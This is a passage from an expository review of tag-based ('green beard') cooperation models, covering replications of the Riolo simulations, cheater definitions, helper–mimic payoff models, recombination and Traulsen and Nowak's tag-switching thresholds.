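The gap came from how ties were settled, and they tested three rules. With two pairings per generation, the donation rate was 4.4 per cent if the agent making the comparison won every tie, 42.6 per cent if the winner was random and 49.6 per cent if the other agent won. At a cost of 0.5 and three pairings, the corresponding rates were 26.2, 45.9 and 46.7 per cent.

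These figures weaken part of the reply to Roberts and Sherratt. The reply used the low donation rate at two pairings as part of its evidence that cooperation had not been built in, but that rate was low mostly because of an unstated convention about ties. The low rates at one pairing and at a cost of 0.6 are better evidence, since they stay below 10 per cent under all three conventions.

Edmonds and Hales matched the original model, then changed its rules one at a time. The table gives donation rates at the standard cost of 0.1. For versions where they compared ways of breaking ties, it gives the rates with ties broken at random.

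| Version | 2 pairings (%) | 3 pairings (%) | 10 pairings (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 2001 rules | 42.6 | 73.7 | 79.4 |
| Tolerance fixed at zero for every agent | 65.4 | 75.3 | 79.0 |
| Donation only if the tag difference is strictly less than tolerance | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Slight noise in the copying of tags | 3.1 | 4.0 | 12.1 |

The cooperation reported in 2001 depended on the model using "≤" instead of "<". Changing to the strict inequality wiped out donation at every number of pairings and every cost tested. Under the strict rule, an agent with zero tolerance refuses its own copies, because a difference of zero is not less than zero. Roberts and Sherratt had also let agents refuse their own copies, by lowering the floor on tolerance, and the outcome was the same.

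Fixing every tolerance at zero instead raises the donation rate slightly above its level under the original rules. Agents then donate only to exact copies of their own tag. Tolerance therefore adds nothing to the average level of cooperation here, even though the simulation is known for similarity-based cooperation and "tides of tolerance". Edmonds and Hales also counted donations between agents with different tags, and the count was almost always close to zero.

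Tolerance does matter if the agent making the comparison wins ties, which is the convention that reproduces the published figures. With tolerance fixed at zero, that convention gives a donation rate of 0.0 per cent at three pairings and only 7.6 per cent at ten. This is probably because agents can then donate only to exact copies, which hardly ever appear when all agents score zero and each keeps its own tag. At the start of a normal run, agents with wide tolerances avoid this problem by donating to partners who are merely similar, which creates the score differences that lead to copying. Similarity may therefore help to start the first cluster, although donation between agents with identical tags sustains it.

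The test with noise does the most damage to the original paper's claim. Edmonds and Hales added a very small random change to each tag at reproduction, in addition to the existing one-in-ten chance of an entirely new tag, so offspring had tags close to their parents' but not identical. If agents had been cooperating because their tags were similar, this should have done little harm. But the donation rate at three pairings fell from 73.7 to 4.0 per cent, or to 1.5 per cent where the agent making the comparison won ties.

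No agent in this version has negative tolerance, so the collapse cannot come from agents that never donate, like Roberts and Sherratt's. Relatives no longer have identical tags, so a minimum tolerance of zero no longer guarantees that they help each other. An agent helps its relatives only if its tolerance is wide enough to cover the small gaps between their tags. An agent with a narrower tolerance gains by donating less while still receiving. Average tolerance fell to 0.005, about a quarter of its value without noise, and most of the helping stopped.

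More pairings did not restore cooperation. The cooperation rate rose to 15.5 per cent at eight pairings, fell at ten, and was lower still in further runs with 20 and 40. Edmonds and Hales did not explain this pattern.

In 2001, Riolo and colleagues concluded that donating to others with sufficiently similar heritable tags can establish cooperation without reciprocity. Edmonds and Hales narrowed this to "compulsory donation to others who have identical heritable tags", which establishes cooperation only where a group of tag clones can replicate itself exactly. They call the narrower result somewhat less significant, which is fair, but exact copying is harder for some tags than others. A badge or one of a few colours passes on unchanged, while a scent made up of many compounds, or an accent, varies a little from parent to child. The need for compulsion is the more serious restriction because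 it applies to both sorts of tag.

### Four definitions of a cheater

Hales returned to the subject with Shade Shutters in a 2013 study in the *Journal of Artificial Societies and Social Simulation*. They suspected that the disagreement depended on what modellers had meant by a cheater, and rebuilt the earlier simulations with four definitions. They later released a version of the code in *The emergence of tag-mediated altruism in structured societies* (Shutters and Hales, 2023).

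- An ultraweak cheater is the only kind possible under the 2001 rules. It may have zero tolerance, but it donates to anyone with its own tag.
- A weak cheater follows Roberts and Sherratt's rule. Its tolerance can drop to minus one millionth, and an upward mutation makes it a donor again.
- A medium cheater has a separate on/off trait for donating. When the trait is off, the agent displays its tag and collects, whatever its tolerance. A later mutation can switch the trait back on.
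- A strong cheater has the same trait, but the change is permanent. Its descendants never donate.

Every run began with donating switched on for all agents, so medium and strong cheaters could arise only by mutation. The agents stood on a ring, and each interacted and compared scores only with agents within a given distance on either side. This arrangement came from a 2006 model by Spector and Klein, who had found that it allowed cooperation despite weak cheaters. When agents dealt only with their two immediate neighbours, the donation rate rose from Roberts and Sherratt's 1.48 per cent to 55.8 per cent, and to 84.1 per cent when the mutation rate was also cut from 0.1 to 0.01.

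Shutters and Hales ran each combination of settings 100 times for 30,000 generations and averaged the donation rate over the last 1,000. The benefit was 1 throughout. The table shows some of their results for 100 agents, three pairings and a cost of 0.1.

| Mutation rate | Neighbours on each side | Ultraweak (%) | Weak (%) | Medium (%) | Strong (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 50 (whole population) | 73.8 | 3.8 | 1.6 | 0.0 |
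| 0.01 | 10 | 97.3 | 16.9 | 5.2 | 0.0 |
| 0.001 | 10 | 99.8 | 48.5 | 0.3 | 0.0 |
| 0.01 | 1 | 91.8 | 86.6 | 15.7 | 0.0 |

The top row uses the settings of the 2001 simulation, and its results support both the original figure and Roberts and Sherratt's objection. With weak cheaters, the donation rate was 3.8 per cent, compared with Roberts and Sherratt's 1.48 per cent. Edmonds and Hales's strict inequality, which is nearly the same rule, had given 0.0 per cent. Differences in how ties were treated may explain the variation, which is small compared with the fall from 73 per cent.

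Local interaction protects cooperation well against weak cheaters but poorly against medium ones. With one neighbour on each side, the rate drops from 86.6 to 15.7 per cent when donating depends on a separate switch. Shutters and Hales tested medium cheaters with populations of 40, 100 and 900, with one, three and ten pairings and with several neighbourhood sizes, and found no rate above 19.4 per cent. Smaller neighbourhoods and more pairings both helped. Shutters and Hales suggest that small neighbourhoods let patches of cooperators develop, and that more pairings make members of a patch more likely to meet.

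They also checked whether weak cheaters were adding to the damage in the runs with medium and strong cheaters, where tolerance could still go negative. Restoring the minimum tolerance of zero raised the rates by an average of only 1.3 per cent with medium cheaters and had no effect with strong ones.

The column of zeros needs some care, because defection is built into the rules of those runs much as cooperation was built into the original. A strong cheater's line never returns to donating, so a population that has lost its last donor can't recover, and 30,000 generations is a long time for 100 agents to keep one. At the 2001 mutation rate of 0.1, this one-way switch would turn off donating in 88 per cent of lines within 20 generations even if cheating brought no advantage.

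The runs with lower mutation rates are better evidence. At a rate of 0.01, mutation alone would stop fewer than a fifth of the lines from giving within 20 generations, yet strong cheaters usually replaced the whole population within 10 to 20, so selection must have caused most of the takeover. But this happened at the very start of the run, when conditions were most favorable to cheaters because tolerances were still spread between 0 and 1 and agents gave to partners with quite different tags. Narrow tag groups did not have time to form, so these runs do not test whether established groups could have held out for longer.

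Shutters and Hales defend the strong definition with examples from nature, such as birds that lay their eggs in other species' nests and parasites that live in ant colonies. These animals display a signal that draws help from their hosts, and they have no helping behaviour towards those hosts to recover. Shutters and Hales think cheaters have the same effect on a population once they are in it, whether they invaded from outside or arose by mutation. That may be so, but the animals in these examples copy their hosts' signals, whereas the simulated cheaters arise among the helpers' own offspring at whatever rate the modeller has chosen.

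The remaining dispute is about how often never-donors arise, the first factor listed in the reply by Riolo and colleagues. That reply reported cooperation with an on/off trait, which puzzled Shutters and Hales because their own medium cheaters left a donation rate of 1.6 per cent at the original settings. Both findings can be right. Shutters and Hales's 2013 study used one mutation rate for tags, tolerance and the switch, so lowering it made both cheaters and new tags rarer. At a rate of 0.001, a population of 100 received a new tag only about once in ten generations. Cooperation with medium cheaters then fell to 0.3 per cent, probably because hardly any new groups were forming. Frequent new tags and rare never-donors would favour the reply's finding, and Shutters and Hales point to earlier support for this. In 2005, Hales and Edmonds varied the mutation rates of tags and behaviour separately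 in a model without tolerance. Cooperation was high when tags mutated sufficiently faster than behaviour, because new cooperative groups formed before defectors invaded the old ones. Shutters and Hales leave open whether the same process operates in the simulations with tolerance.

Later work by participants on both sides met most of the critics' demands. Edmonds (2013), in *Multi-Patch Cooperative Specialists With Tags Can Resist Strong Cheaters*, describes the earlier models as either having cooperation "programmed in" or being vulnerable to strong cheaters, and proposes a model with several separate patches as an answer. Axelrod also moved to a model in which agents could carry a tag without helping others who had it. Using this model, Hammond and Axelrod (2006) found that a bias towards apparently similar partners becomes widespread only if offspring stay near their parents.

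The reply's distinction between groups and populations has held up better than its claims about the 2001 rules. Traulsen and Nowak (2007), in *Chromodynamics of Cooperation in Finite Populations*, dropped tolerance and let agents with the same tag refuse to cooperate with each other, in a population with no spatial structure. In their simulations, defectors take over each cooperating group, and cooperation then starts again under another tag. Whether cooperators are more common than defectors over time depends on how often mutations change behaviour alone, compared with behaviour and tag together.

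## Why do mimics spread, and what does cheap imitation change?

Defectors took over every cooperating group in Traulsen and Nowak's simulations, and a model small enough to solve by hand shows why. This illustrative model does not come from the literature, although several published models resemble parts of it.

A large population has a single tag, and its members meet at random. A share x of them are helpers and a share y are mimics. The remaining agents have no tag, and they neither give nor receive. Displaying the tag costs a mimic an extra amount k per encounter, which a helper does not pay. If each agent has one chance to give and one to receive in every encounter, the average payoffs are

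helper: bx − c(x + y)

mimic: bx − k

untagged agent: 0.

A helper receives b when its partner is another helper, which happens with probability x, and loses c when its partner has the tag, which happens with probability x + y. A mimic receives just as many donations and gives none.

### Helping can pay and still lose

Helpers do better than untagged agents if bx > c(x + y), which rearranges to

x/(x + y) > c/b.

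The left side is the share of tag bearers who help. With b = 1 and c = 0.1, helpers do better than agents without the tag as long as more than one bearer in ten helps.

Mimics do better than helpers if bx − k > bx − c(x + y), or

k < c(x + y).

The benefit b cancels because both types receive the same donations for carrying the tag. A mimic saves c whenever it meets a bearer, and imitation is advantageous if this saving is larger than k.

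Suppose that 60 per cent of the population are helpers and 20 per cent are mimics. Three quarters of the bearers help, far more than the required tenth, and a helper earns 0.6 − 0.08 = 0.52 while an untagged agent earns nothing. A mimic earns 0.6 − k, which is more than a helper earns if k is below 0.08. At k = 0.05, a mimic earns 0.55, so helpers gain on the untagged agents while losing ground to the mimics. A larger benefit would not protect the helpers. If b were 10, a helper would earn 5.92 and a mimic 6 − k, so the threshold would still be 0.08.

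Mimics do better than helpers only when k is below a threshold, which rises as the tag becomes more common. The threshold is 0.01 when a tenth of the population has the tag and 0.1 when everyone does. A tag with k = 0.05 is safe from mimics until half the population has it. If k is at least as large as c, mimics never do better than helpers.

Roberts and Sherratt's never-donors cut the donation rate to 1.48 per cent. They inherited their tag and lost no extra payoff by carrying it, so k was zero.

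With k = 0, selection does not remove the mimics once the helpers are gone, because mimics and untagged agents both earn zero. A new helper with the same tag would donate to the mimics and get nothing back. Cooperation could restart only if the mimics dwindled by chance or if helpers arose with a new tag.

### Helpers, mimics and untagged agents in turn

If imitation has a small cost, the helpers still die out, but the mimics die out after them. The table gives payoffs for b = 1, c = 0.1 and k = 0.05 in four populations that represent successive stages.

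| Helpers (x) | Mimics (y) | Untagged | Helper's payoff | Mimic's payoff | Untagged payoff | Who does best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.89 | 0.089 | 0.050 | 0 | Helpers |
| 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.520 | 0.550 | 0 | Mimics |
| 0.04 | 0.86 | 0.10 | −0.050 | −0.010 | 0 | Untagged agents |
| 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.97 | 0.007 | −0.040 | 0 | Helpers |

Helpers first spread among untagged agents. When the tag is common enough, mimics overtake them. With few helpers left to exploit, the mimics gain less from the tag than the 0.05 they lose per encounter by displaying it, so untagged agents displace them. Once the mimics are rare, a few surviving helpers can multiply again under the same tag.

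To see whether this cycle settles down, let each type grow at a rate equal to its payoff minus the population average. Write s = x + y for the share of the population that bears the tag and f = x/s for the share of bearers who help. Then

df/dt = f(1 − f)(k − cs)

ds/dt = s(1 − s)[(b − c)fs − k(1 − f)].

Both rates are zero when s = k/c and f = c/b. With the values in the table, half the population then has the tag and a tenth of the tagged agents help, so 5 per cent are helpers, 45 per cent are mimics and 50 per cent are untagged, all earning nothing. A population that starts close to this mixture circles around it and moves further away on each circuit, by a factor of about nine for these values.

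In a population of a few hundred agents, such swings would soon eliminate one of the types. Untagged agents are the most likely to disappear, because they earn nothing while the tag group prospers. The cycle can then continue only if mutation reintroduces them. The equations show that a cost between 0 and c can produce a cycle, but they give no reason to expect a regular one in nature.

The cycle partly resembles those in published models. In Traulsen and Schuster's two-tag model, random changes towards tolerance drive the cycle, and imitation does not reduce an agent's payoff. In Traulsen and Nowak's model, cooperators recover, but under a different tag.

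A closer parallel comes from bacteria that make bacteriocins, toxins that kill competing bacteria but spare the producer's own clones. *Greenbeards* (Gardner and West, 2010) points out that some bacteria can evolve resistance to the toxin, though this reduces their fitness. The result can be a lasting balance between producers, resistant bacteria and sensitive ones that resembles rock, paper, scissors. The resistant bacteria correspond to mimics, since they are protected without having to make the toxin, and their resistance carries a fitness penalty like k. Unlike helpers, which gain by helping one another, producers gain by harming others.

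### Costs that fall on everyone

A tag that is hard to maintain gives helpers no advantage over mimics if the burden is the same for both. Suppose that maintaining the tag lowers every bearer's payoff by m per encounter. Helpers then receive bx − c(x + y) − m, and mimics receive bx − k − m. The m cancels when the two are compared, so mimics still do better than helpers whenever k < c(x + y).

The shared cost also makes it harder for helpers to get started. With no mimics present, helpers earn x(b − c) − m, which is positive only if x > m/(b − c). With m = 0.05, they must already make up about 5.6 per cent of the population to spread. Without the cost, they can spread from any starting share. The cost does help remove mimics, who lose m per encounter once no helpers remain and so give way to untagged agents. But helpers must then exceed about 5.6 per cent of the population before they can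 spread again.

A tag protects helpers from mimics only if it is harder for mimics to acquire than for helpers. Accents meet this condition because people who grow up with an accent acquire it without deliberate effort, while an adult outsider may need years of practice.

The number of encounters matters too, because an outsider can spread the one-time loss from acquiring the tag over all of them. If that loss is 2 units, k is 0.2 for an outsider that will have ten encounters and 0.02 for one that will have a hundred. In the population with 60 per cent helpers and 20 per cent mimics, only the second outsider gains by imitating. A tag that keeps out passing strangers may therefore fail against outsiders who intend to stay.

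### Inherited tags and copied tags

A helper's selfish child grows up with the accent without any extra effort, so k is usually zero for a mimic by descent. The defences against the two kinds of mimic therefore have little in common.

| Defence | Effect on mimics by descent | Effect on mimics by copying |
|---|---|---|
| A tag that outsiders find hard to acquire | None, because they inherit the tag | Raises k and stops them if k exceeds c(x + y) |
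| Tight linkage between the genes for tag and helping | Makes them rarer | None |
| A single gene that produces both tag and helping | Makes them rarer still, because a mutation must stop the helping and spare the tag | None |
| Checking how a bearer has behaved before | Exposes them | Exposes them |

Checking past behaviour works against both, but it needs the memory or reputation that tags were supposed to make unnecessary.

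A high k removes the advantage of imitating, so mimics fail however often they appear. Genetic linkage makes new mimics rarer but leaves their advantage unchanged. Among 1,000 helpers, if each offspring has a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing the helping behaviour, about one mimic appears per generation. If the chance is one in a million, the first mimic appears after about a thousand generations on average, and it then does just as well against the helpers as it would have done at the start. Linkage therefore delays invasion, which may be enough for cooperation to persist if new groups form faster than old ones collapse.

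### How recombination separates tag and helping

Mimics by descent can arise through recombination as well as mutation. In sexual organisms, recombination shuffles the genes that each parent received from its own two parents. Unless one gene produces both the tag and the helping, an offspring can inherit the tag gene from one grandparent and a gene for not helping from another.

Let g be the share of chromosomes that carry the tag gene, h the share that carry the helping gene, and P the share that carry both. If the two genes were independent, P would equal gh, so the association between them is D = P − gh. Let r be the recombination rate, the probability that the two positions on an offspring's chromosome come from different parental chromosomes. (The coefficient of relationship has the same letter but is a different quantity.) With probability 1 − r, the old combination passes on intact,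 and the chromosome has both genes with probability P. With probability r, it combines genes from two chromosomes, and under random mating both are present with probability gh. So

P(next) = (1 − r)P + rgh,

and subtracting gh from both sides gives

D(next) = (1 − r)D.

The association is multiplied by 1 − r in every generation. Genes on different chromosomes have r = 0.5, so about 3 per cent (0.5⁵) of their association remains after five generations. Genes that lie close together on the same chromosome stay associated much longer.

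| Recombination rate (r) | Association left after 5 generations | Association left after 50 generations | Generations until half is lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3% | practically none | 1 |
| 0.1 | 59% | 0.5% | 7 |
| 0.01 | 95% | 61% | 69 |
| 0.001 | 99.5% | 95% | 693 |

Suppose that half the chromosomes carry both the tag gene and the helping gene, the other half carry neither, and the recombination rate r is 0.5. At first, every chromosome with the tag gene also has the helping gene. That proportion falls to 75 per cent after one generation and to 51.6 per cent after five, close to the 50 per cent expected by chance.

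The helping gene stops spreading before its association with the tag has completely gone. At the start, agents with the gene receive help 50 percentage points more often than agents without it, and this gap halves in each generation. Since half of all partners bear the tag, helpers incur the cost of 0.1 in half their encounters, so the gap must exceed 5 percentage points for the gene to spread. The gap is 6.25 points after three generations and 3.1 after four. By then 53 per cent of bearers still help, but recombination has also put the helping gene into agents without the tag, which donate to bearers and receive nothing.

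This calculation leaves out selection, which can restore an association that recombination breaks up. Gardner and West give the example of side-blotched lizards, in which blue-throated males recognise each other and cooperate to guard their mates. The genes for throat colour and cooperation are physically separate, but strong selection connected with the mating system keeps them associated.

Asexual organisms avoid most of this reshuffling, so Gardner, in *The greenbeard effect*, expects green beards to be relatively more common among them, although they are still exposed to mutation.

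### Gardner and West on green beards and their imitators

Gardner and West distinguish four kinds of green beard, correcting the common belief that there is only one. The kinds differ in whether bearers help other bearers or harm non-bearers, and in whether they choose their targets or treat everyone alike. The table gives the condition under which each kind spreads in a large, well-mixed population. Here p is the share of green beards, d is the harm to the victim and a is what the attacker loses by inflicting it.

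| What a bearer does | Condition for spreading |
|---|---|
| Helps only bearers | b/c > 1 |
| Helps everyone, but only bearers can benefit | b/c > 1/p |
| Harms only non-bearers | d/a > (1 − p)/p |
| Harms everyone, but bearers are immune | d/a > 1/p |

Helpers with a tag belong in the top row. Gardner and West calculate the advantage of their gene as p(b − c), the same as a helper's payoff in the illustrative model when there are no mimics. This is positive however rare the gene is, but the other three kinds lose out when they are rare. With b = 1 and c = 0.1, for example, a green beard that helps indiscriminately must already make up more than a tenth of the population to spread. Gardner and West show that it can still get started if the population is divided into local patches with little migration between them, since a gene that is rare overall may be common in one patch.

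They call a mimic a "falsebeard" and conclude that selection favours it at every frequency once an individual can have the beard without the behaviour. They assert this without proof, but the general fitness equations in the paper's appendix confirm it. In a population where everyone has the beard and a share p helps, a true green beard has fitness 1 + pb − c and a falsebeard has fitness 1 + pb, so the falsebeard's advantage is c whatever the value of p. This case corresponds to k = 0 and x + y = 1 in the illustrative model.

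Gardner and West list several ways falsebeards can arise. A mutation can alter the green-beard gene itself, recombination can separate the beard from the behaviour, or a gene elsewhere in the genome can suppress the behaviour and leave the beard intact. In each case, the mimics inherit the beard from green-beard ancestors. The analysis does not cover outsiders that evolve or learn a copy of the beard, so it is of little help in explaining the mimicry of tags such as uniforms and accents.

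Ågren and Clark describe a genetic conflict in which a suppressor gene, a mutation elsewhere in the genome, silences the helping. Gardner and West agree that such a mutation could spread but deny that this shows a conflict, because a mutation in the green-beard gene itself that stopped the helping and kept the beard would have the same advantage.

They also consider a suppressor that removes both the beard and the helping. Its bearers neither give nor receive help, so they do worse than green beards. The same is true of a mutation in the green-beard gene that removes both traits, so selection acts in the same direction throughout the genome.

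Gardner and West later qualified this conclusion. *Are greenbeards intragenomic outlaws?* (Biernaskie, West and Gardner, 2011) modelled selection at different places in the genome and found that a green beard can be in conflict with other genes if the animals that interact are also relatives. As Gardner explains in his later primer, helping a beardless sibling does not benefit a green-beard gene, but it may benefit other genes in the same animal, because the sibling probably carries copies of some of them. Selection can therefore favour genes that restore help to beardless kin. The earlier conclusion still holds for unrelated partners, and the correction does not change the advantage of falsebeards.

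### How close must the link be?

Not everyone accepts that the tag and the helping need a single gene or a very tight cluster. Trubenová and Hager (2019), in *Green beards in the light of indirect genetic effects*, replaced the distinction between helpers and cheats with two traits that vary continuously, the strength of an animal's signal and its tendency to help. Animals form random groups of N, and each helps its whole group more if the others signal strongly. The tendency to help then increases if its genetic correlation with signalling exceeds

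−β_N / [(N − 1) × β_S × Ψ] × √(V_a/V_s).

Here β_N is the effect of an animal's helping on its own fitness, which is negative, and β_S is the effect on its fitness of the help it receives from each partner. Ψ measures how strongly a partner's signal increases helping, and V_a and V_s are the genetic variances of helping and signalling. With N = 15, β_N = −1, β_S = 1 and equal variances, the required correlation is 0.07 when Ψ = 1 and 0.71 when Ψ = 0.1. When Ψ = 0.01, helping cannot increase, because the required correlation is 7.1 and a correlation cannot exceed 1.

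Like the requirement that more than a tenth of bearers help, this result concerns whether helping is advantageous at a given moment. It does not show that cooperation can survive mimics. The simulations leave out recombination and new mutations, which could weaken the correlation.

Trubenová and Hager tested one cheat directly. After 500 generations, they introduced a single animal with a strong signal and little tendency to help, then ran the simulation for another 500. The cheat's descendants took over less often as the number of groups increased, and the initial correlation made no visible difference. They had expected the effect of population size, because a single newcomer is less likely to take over a larger population. But a larger population would also produce more cheats by mutation, so the test probably overstates the protection that size provides.

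Aubier and Lerch (2024) reached a less hopeful conclusion in *The role of pleiotropy and population structure in the evolution of altruism*, using a model that separates the effect of a green beard from assortment that has other causes, such as relatives living close together. When that other assortment is too weak to support altruism, a green beard adds much only if a single gene controls both the signal and the altruism, because statistical associations between separate genes have too little effect. When the other assortment is strong enough by itself, signalling and discrimination spread along with altruism without causing it. Finding a marker, recognition and helping together in one species therefore does not show that the marker made the helping evolve.

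Gardner and West criticise several explanations of human cooperation for relying on an unacknowledged green beard. One is Robert Frank's 1987 model, in which honest people differ observably from cheats. Gardner and West argue that this cooperation would not last if cheats could display the same sign as honest people.

Koliofotis (2021), in *The red-beard evolutionary explanation of human sociality*, accepts this criticism of Frank's model, which allowed only cooperators with one marker and defectors with another. A defector with the cooperators' marker would drive cooperation to extinction. But Koliofotis thinks Frank's wider theory avoids the problem. On that theory, a social emotion such as sympathy causes both the cooperative behaviour and its outward sign, such as a facial expression. A change that removed the behaviour would therefore also remove the sign.

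That argument works only if nothing can come between the emotion and the behaviour. A mutation that weakened sympathy altogether would remove both the expression and the help, as Koliofotis says. But a mutation that left the feeling intact and made people less willing to act on it would keep the expression but lose the help, and selection would favour it. The theory also requires the expression to be hard to fake. An actor who looks convincingly sympathetic without feeling sympathy is a mimic by copying, and this is possible even if the same emotion causes both the expression and the help in sincere people.

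## Can cooperators escape mimics by changing tags?

Helpers that cannot stop mimics from displaying their tag may still escape them by adopting another. The idea grew out of work on how a population can leave a convention that is stable but poor. *Efficiency in evolutionary games* (Robson, 1990) described a mutant that could break a population out of such a convention. The mutant displays a signal that does not lower its payoff, and it behaves differently towards anyone who shows the same signal. Robson called this a secret handshake.

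### The secret handshake

His simplest example is a coordination game. Suppose that two agents earn 2 each if both play A, 1 each if both play B and nothing if they differ, and that everyone plays B. An agent that switches to A on its own earns nothing, so the population stays with B. Robson's mutant plays A with anyone who gives the signal and B with everyone else. If a share x of the population are mutants, a mutant earns 1 + x on average and everyone else earns 1, so the mutants spread. Once they have taken over, everybody plays A, and an agent that gives the signal and then plays B earns nothing, so nobody gains by abusing the signal.

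In the donation game, an agent can gain by mimicking the cooperators' signal. In a population where nobody gives, mutants that signal and give only to others that signal earn 0.9x on average with b = 1 and c = 0.1, where x is their share of the population, while the others earn nothing. The mutants take over, but an agent that signals without giving then earns 1 while its neighbours earn 0.9. Robson concluded that the better outcome of a one-shot prisoner's dilemma could be "temporarily but not permanently attained". He was more hopeful about the repeated game, where a partner can respond to a cheat in the next round.

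Even if each handshake works only temporarily, there could still be a lot of cooperation overall if a new handshake appeared soon after each failure. Traulsen and Nowak describe a permanent race in which cooperators invent handshakes and defectors crack them. They compare it to fashion, where early adopters move on once everyone follows the trend, and to file-sharing networks, where people who contribute good files start a new network after freeloaders overrun the old one.

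David Hales simulated a similar race in 2000. His agents played a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, preferably with a partner that had an identical tag. A tag was a string of bits, and the strategy was one more bit. If every bit has the same chance of flipping, a long tag changes much more often than the strategy. With 32 tag bits and a chance of 0.001 per bit, about 3.2 per cent of offspring get a new tag and 0.1 per cent get a new strategy. In Hales and Edmonds's later simulations, cooperation needed tags to change much more often than strategies.

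### How fast is fast enough?

Traulsen and Nowak expressed the outcome of this race as a condition on b/c. In their model, each agent has one of K tags and is either a cooperator or a defector. Agents interact only with others that have the same tag, and when a cooperator interacts, it loses c and its partner gains b. At each step, two agents drawn at random compare payoffs, and one may copy the other's tag and strategy. Copying is more likely the further the other's payoff exceeds its own. Occasionally an agent switches to a random tag and strategy.

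In one run with 50 agents, b = 1 and c = 0.5, red cooperators dominated the population until about step 1,200, when red defectors displaced them. Blue cooperators took over at about step 4,500 and blue defectors at about step 6,000. Defectors dominated for 3,300 of those 6,000 steps, partly because a lone cooperator with a new tag has nobody to cooperate with, so it does no better than the defectors around it until another cooperator with the same tag appears by chance.

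The derivation assumes that mutations are rare enough for each new type to take over or die out before the next one appears. Let u be the rate of mutations that change only the strategy, and v the rate of mutations that change both strategy and tag. Both rates are the same for cooperators and defectors. Mutations that change only the tag can be ignored because they do not affect whether the population cooperates.

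When a mutation changes only strategy, cooperators compete with mimics that have the same tag. A mimic's payoff exceeds a cooperator's by c for as long as they compete, as in the illustrative model with k = 0 and a tag that everyone has.

When a mutation changes both tag and strategy, cooperators with one tag compete against defectors with another. If the cooperators make up a share x of the population, they earn x(b − c) and the defectors earn nothing. The cooperators' advantage rises from 0 when they are rare to b − c when they make up almost the whole population, and averages (b − c)/2.

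When selection is weak, the chance that cooperators replace defectors differs from the chance of the reverse by an amount proportional to the cooperators' average lead. In a large population, cooperators gain in proportion to v(b − c)/2 from the double mutations and lose in proportion to uc from the single ones. They are more common than defectors over time if

v(b − c)/2 > uc, which rearranges to b/c > 1 + 2u/v.

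Traulsen and Nowak also give a shortcut. They multiply the payoff table for a contest under the same tag by u and the table for a contest under different tags by v, add the two tables, and check whether the cooperators' row has the larger sum. The cooperators' row sums to (u + v)(b − c) − uc and the defectors' row to ub, which gives the same condition.

With b = 1 and c = 0.1, cooperators have the advantage as long as changes of strategy alone are less than 4.5 times as frequent as changes of both traits. All the mimics here are mimics by descent, because when a group of cooperators fills the whole population, no outsiders are left to copy its tag.

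### Genes and culture

Everything now depends on u/v, and so on how agents acquire their tags and strategies. Traulsen and Nowak work through three cases.

If separate genes control the two traits, both must mutate at once to produce a cooperator with a new tag. Suppose one bit codes for the strategy and m bits code for the tag, and each bit flips with probability μ. The strategy then changes alone with probability u = μ(1 − μ)^m and together with the tag with probability v = μ²m(1 − μ)^(m−1), if we ignore double mutations within the tag. With μ = 0.001 and ten tag bits, u is about a hundred times v, and b/c must exceed about 201. With a hundred tag bits, the threshold is still about 21.

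In the second case, one gene affects both traits. An even number of 1s in its first n bits means cooperation and an odd number means defection, so flipping any one of these bits changes the strategy. The tag uses L of these n bits as well as some others. A flip in the shared part changes both traits, so v = Lμ and u = (n − L)μ. If n = 10, the threshold is 19 with one shared bit, 9 with two and 3 with five. If all ten are shared, the gene is an ideal green beard, and the threshold is 1 because a cooperator that mutates into a defector also loses its tag.

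In the third, cultural case, an agent can switch to any other combination of tag and strategy at the same rate μ, so u = μ and v = (K − 1)μ. The threshold is 3 with two tags, 1.22 with ten and 1.02 with a hundred. Traulsen and Nowak call the limit of many tags "altruistic freedom" because cooperators then need only b > c.

| How agents acquire tag and strategy | b/c must exceed | Example |
|---|---|---|
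| Separate genes | 1 + 2(1 − μ)/(μm) | 201 for μ = 0.001 and m = 10 |
| One gene for both | (2n − L)/L | 3 for n = 10 and L = 5 |
| Culture, all K tags equally reachable | (K + 1)/(K − 1) | 3 for K = 2, 1.22 for K = 10 |

The cultural case underestimates how often new defectors would keep a useful tag. It assumes that they choose their tags at random, so with ten tags a new defector keeps the one that brings in donations only one time in ten. Someone who decides to stop helping has good reason to keep that tag. The same assumption is more reasonable for Traulsen and Nowak's example of a red defector who sees that nobody cooperates under the red tag any more and tries blue cooperation instead. If switching strategy and keeping the tag were ten times as likely as any other switch, the threshold for ten tags would be 1 + 20/9, or 3.2.

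### What "favoured" means here

The condition requires only that cooperators be more common than defectors on average over a long time. Even when it holds, defectors still overrun every cooperating group. The run with 50 agents, for example, had a b/c of 2, well above the threshold of 1.22. With that run's settings, and payoffs averaged over all possible partners, the standard formula for such contests gives a single mimic a chance of about 0.41 of taking over a cooperating population. A single cooperator with a new tag has a chance of about 0.07 of taking over a population of defectors, compared with 0.02 for a mutant with no advantage. With ten equally reachable tags and very rare mutations, the population would spend about 62 per cent of its time cooperating and the rest defecting.

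The derivation also assumes that mutation is as likely to produce helping as to remove it. Traulsen and Nowak point out that as selection becomes very weak, any asymmetry in the mutation rates decides which strategy is more common. In real organisms a random mutation is more likely to break a behaviour than to create one, so assuming equal rates probably overstates how well cooperators do.

A very large population, or one with frequent mutations, always contains a few defectors with each possible tag, so a cooperator cannot escape mimics by changing its tag. In Traulsen and Nowak's simulations with 100 agents, the b/c required for cooperation rises with the mutation rate, although cooperation can still evolve if the benefit is large enough.

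### Many tags at once

The threshold of 201 for separate genes results from the assumption that a population has at most two types at a time. The threshold makes tag-based cooperation seem unlikely in most of nature, where one gene rarely controls both a marker and a behaviour. It is also hard to reconcile with Hales's simulation, whose agents had separate bits for tag and strategy.

Jansen and van Baalen (2006), in *Altruism through beard chromodynamics*, had already studied a population in which many tags coexist. One gene sets an individual's beard colour and another determines whether that individual helps others with the same colour. The population has spatial structure, so interactions are mostly local. Traulsen and Nowak report that tags produced high levels of cooperation in this model even where spatial structure alone would have supported none.

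Loosening the link between the two genes dampened the oscillations in the population, preserved more beard colours and led to more cooperation, according to the summary of the result in Wu, Fu and Wang (2018), *Phenotype affinity mediated interactions can facilitate the evolution of cooperation*. This is surprising because tight linkage makes mimics by descent rarer, so one might expect it to help cooperation.

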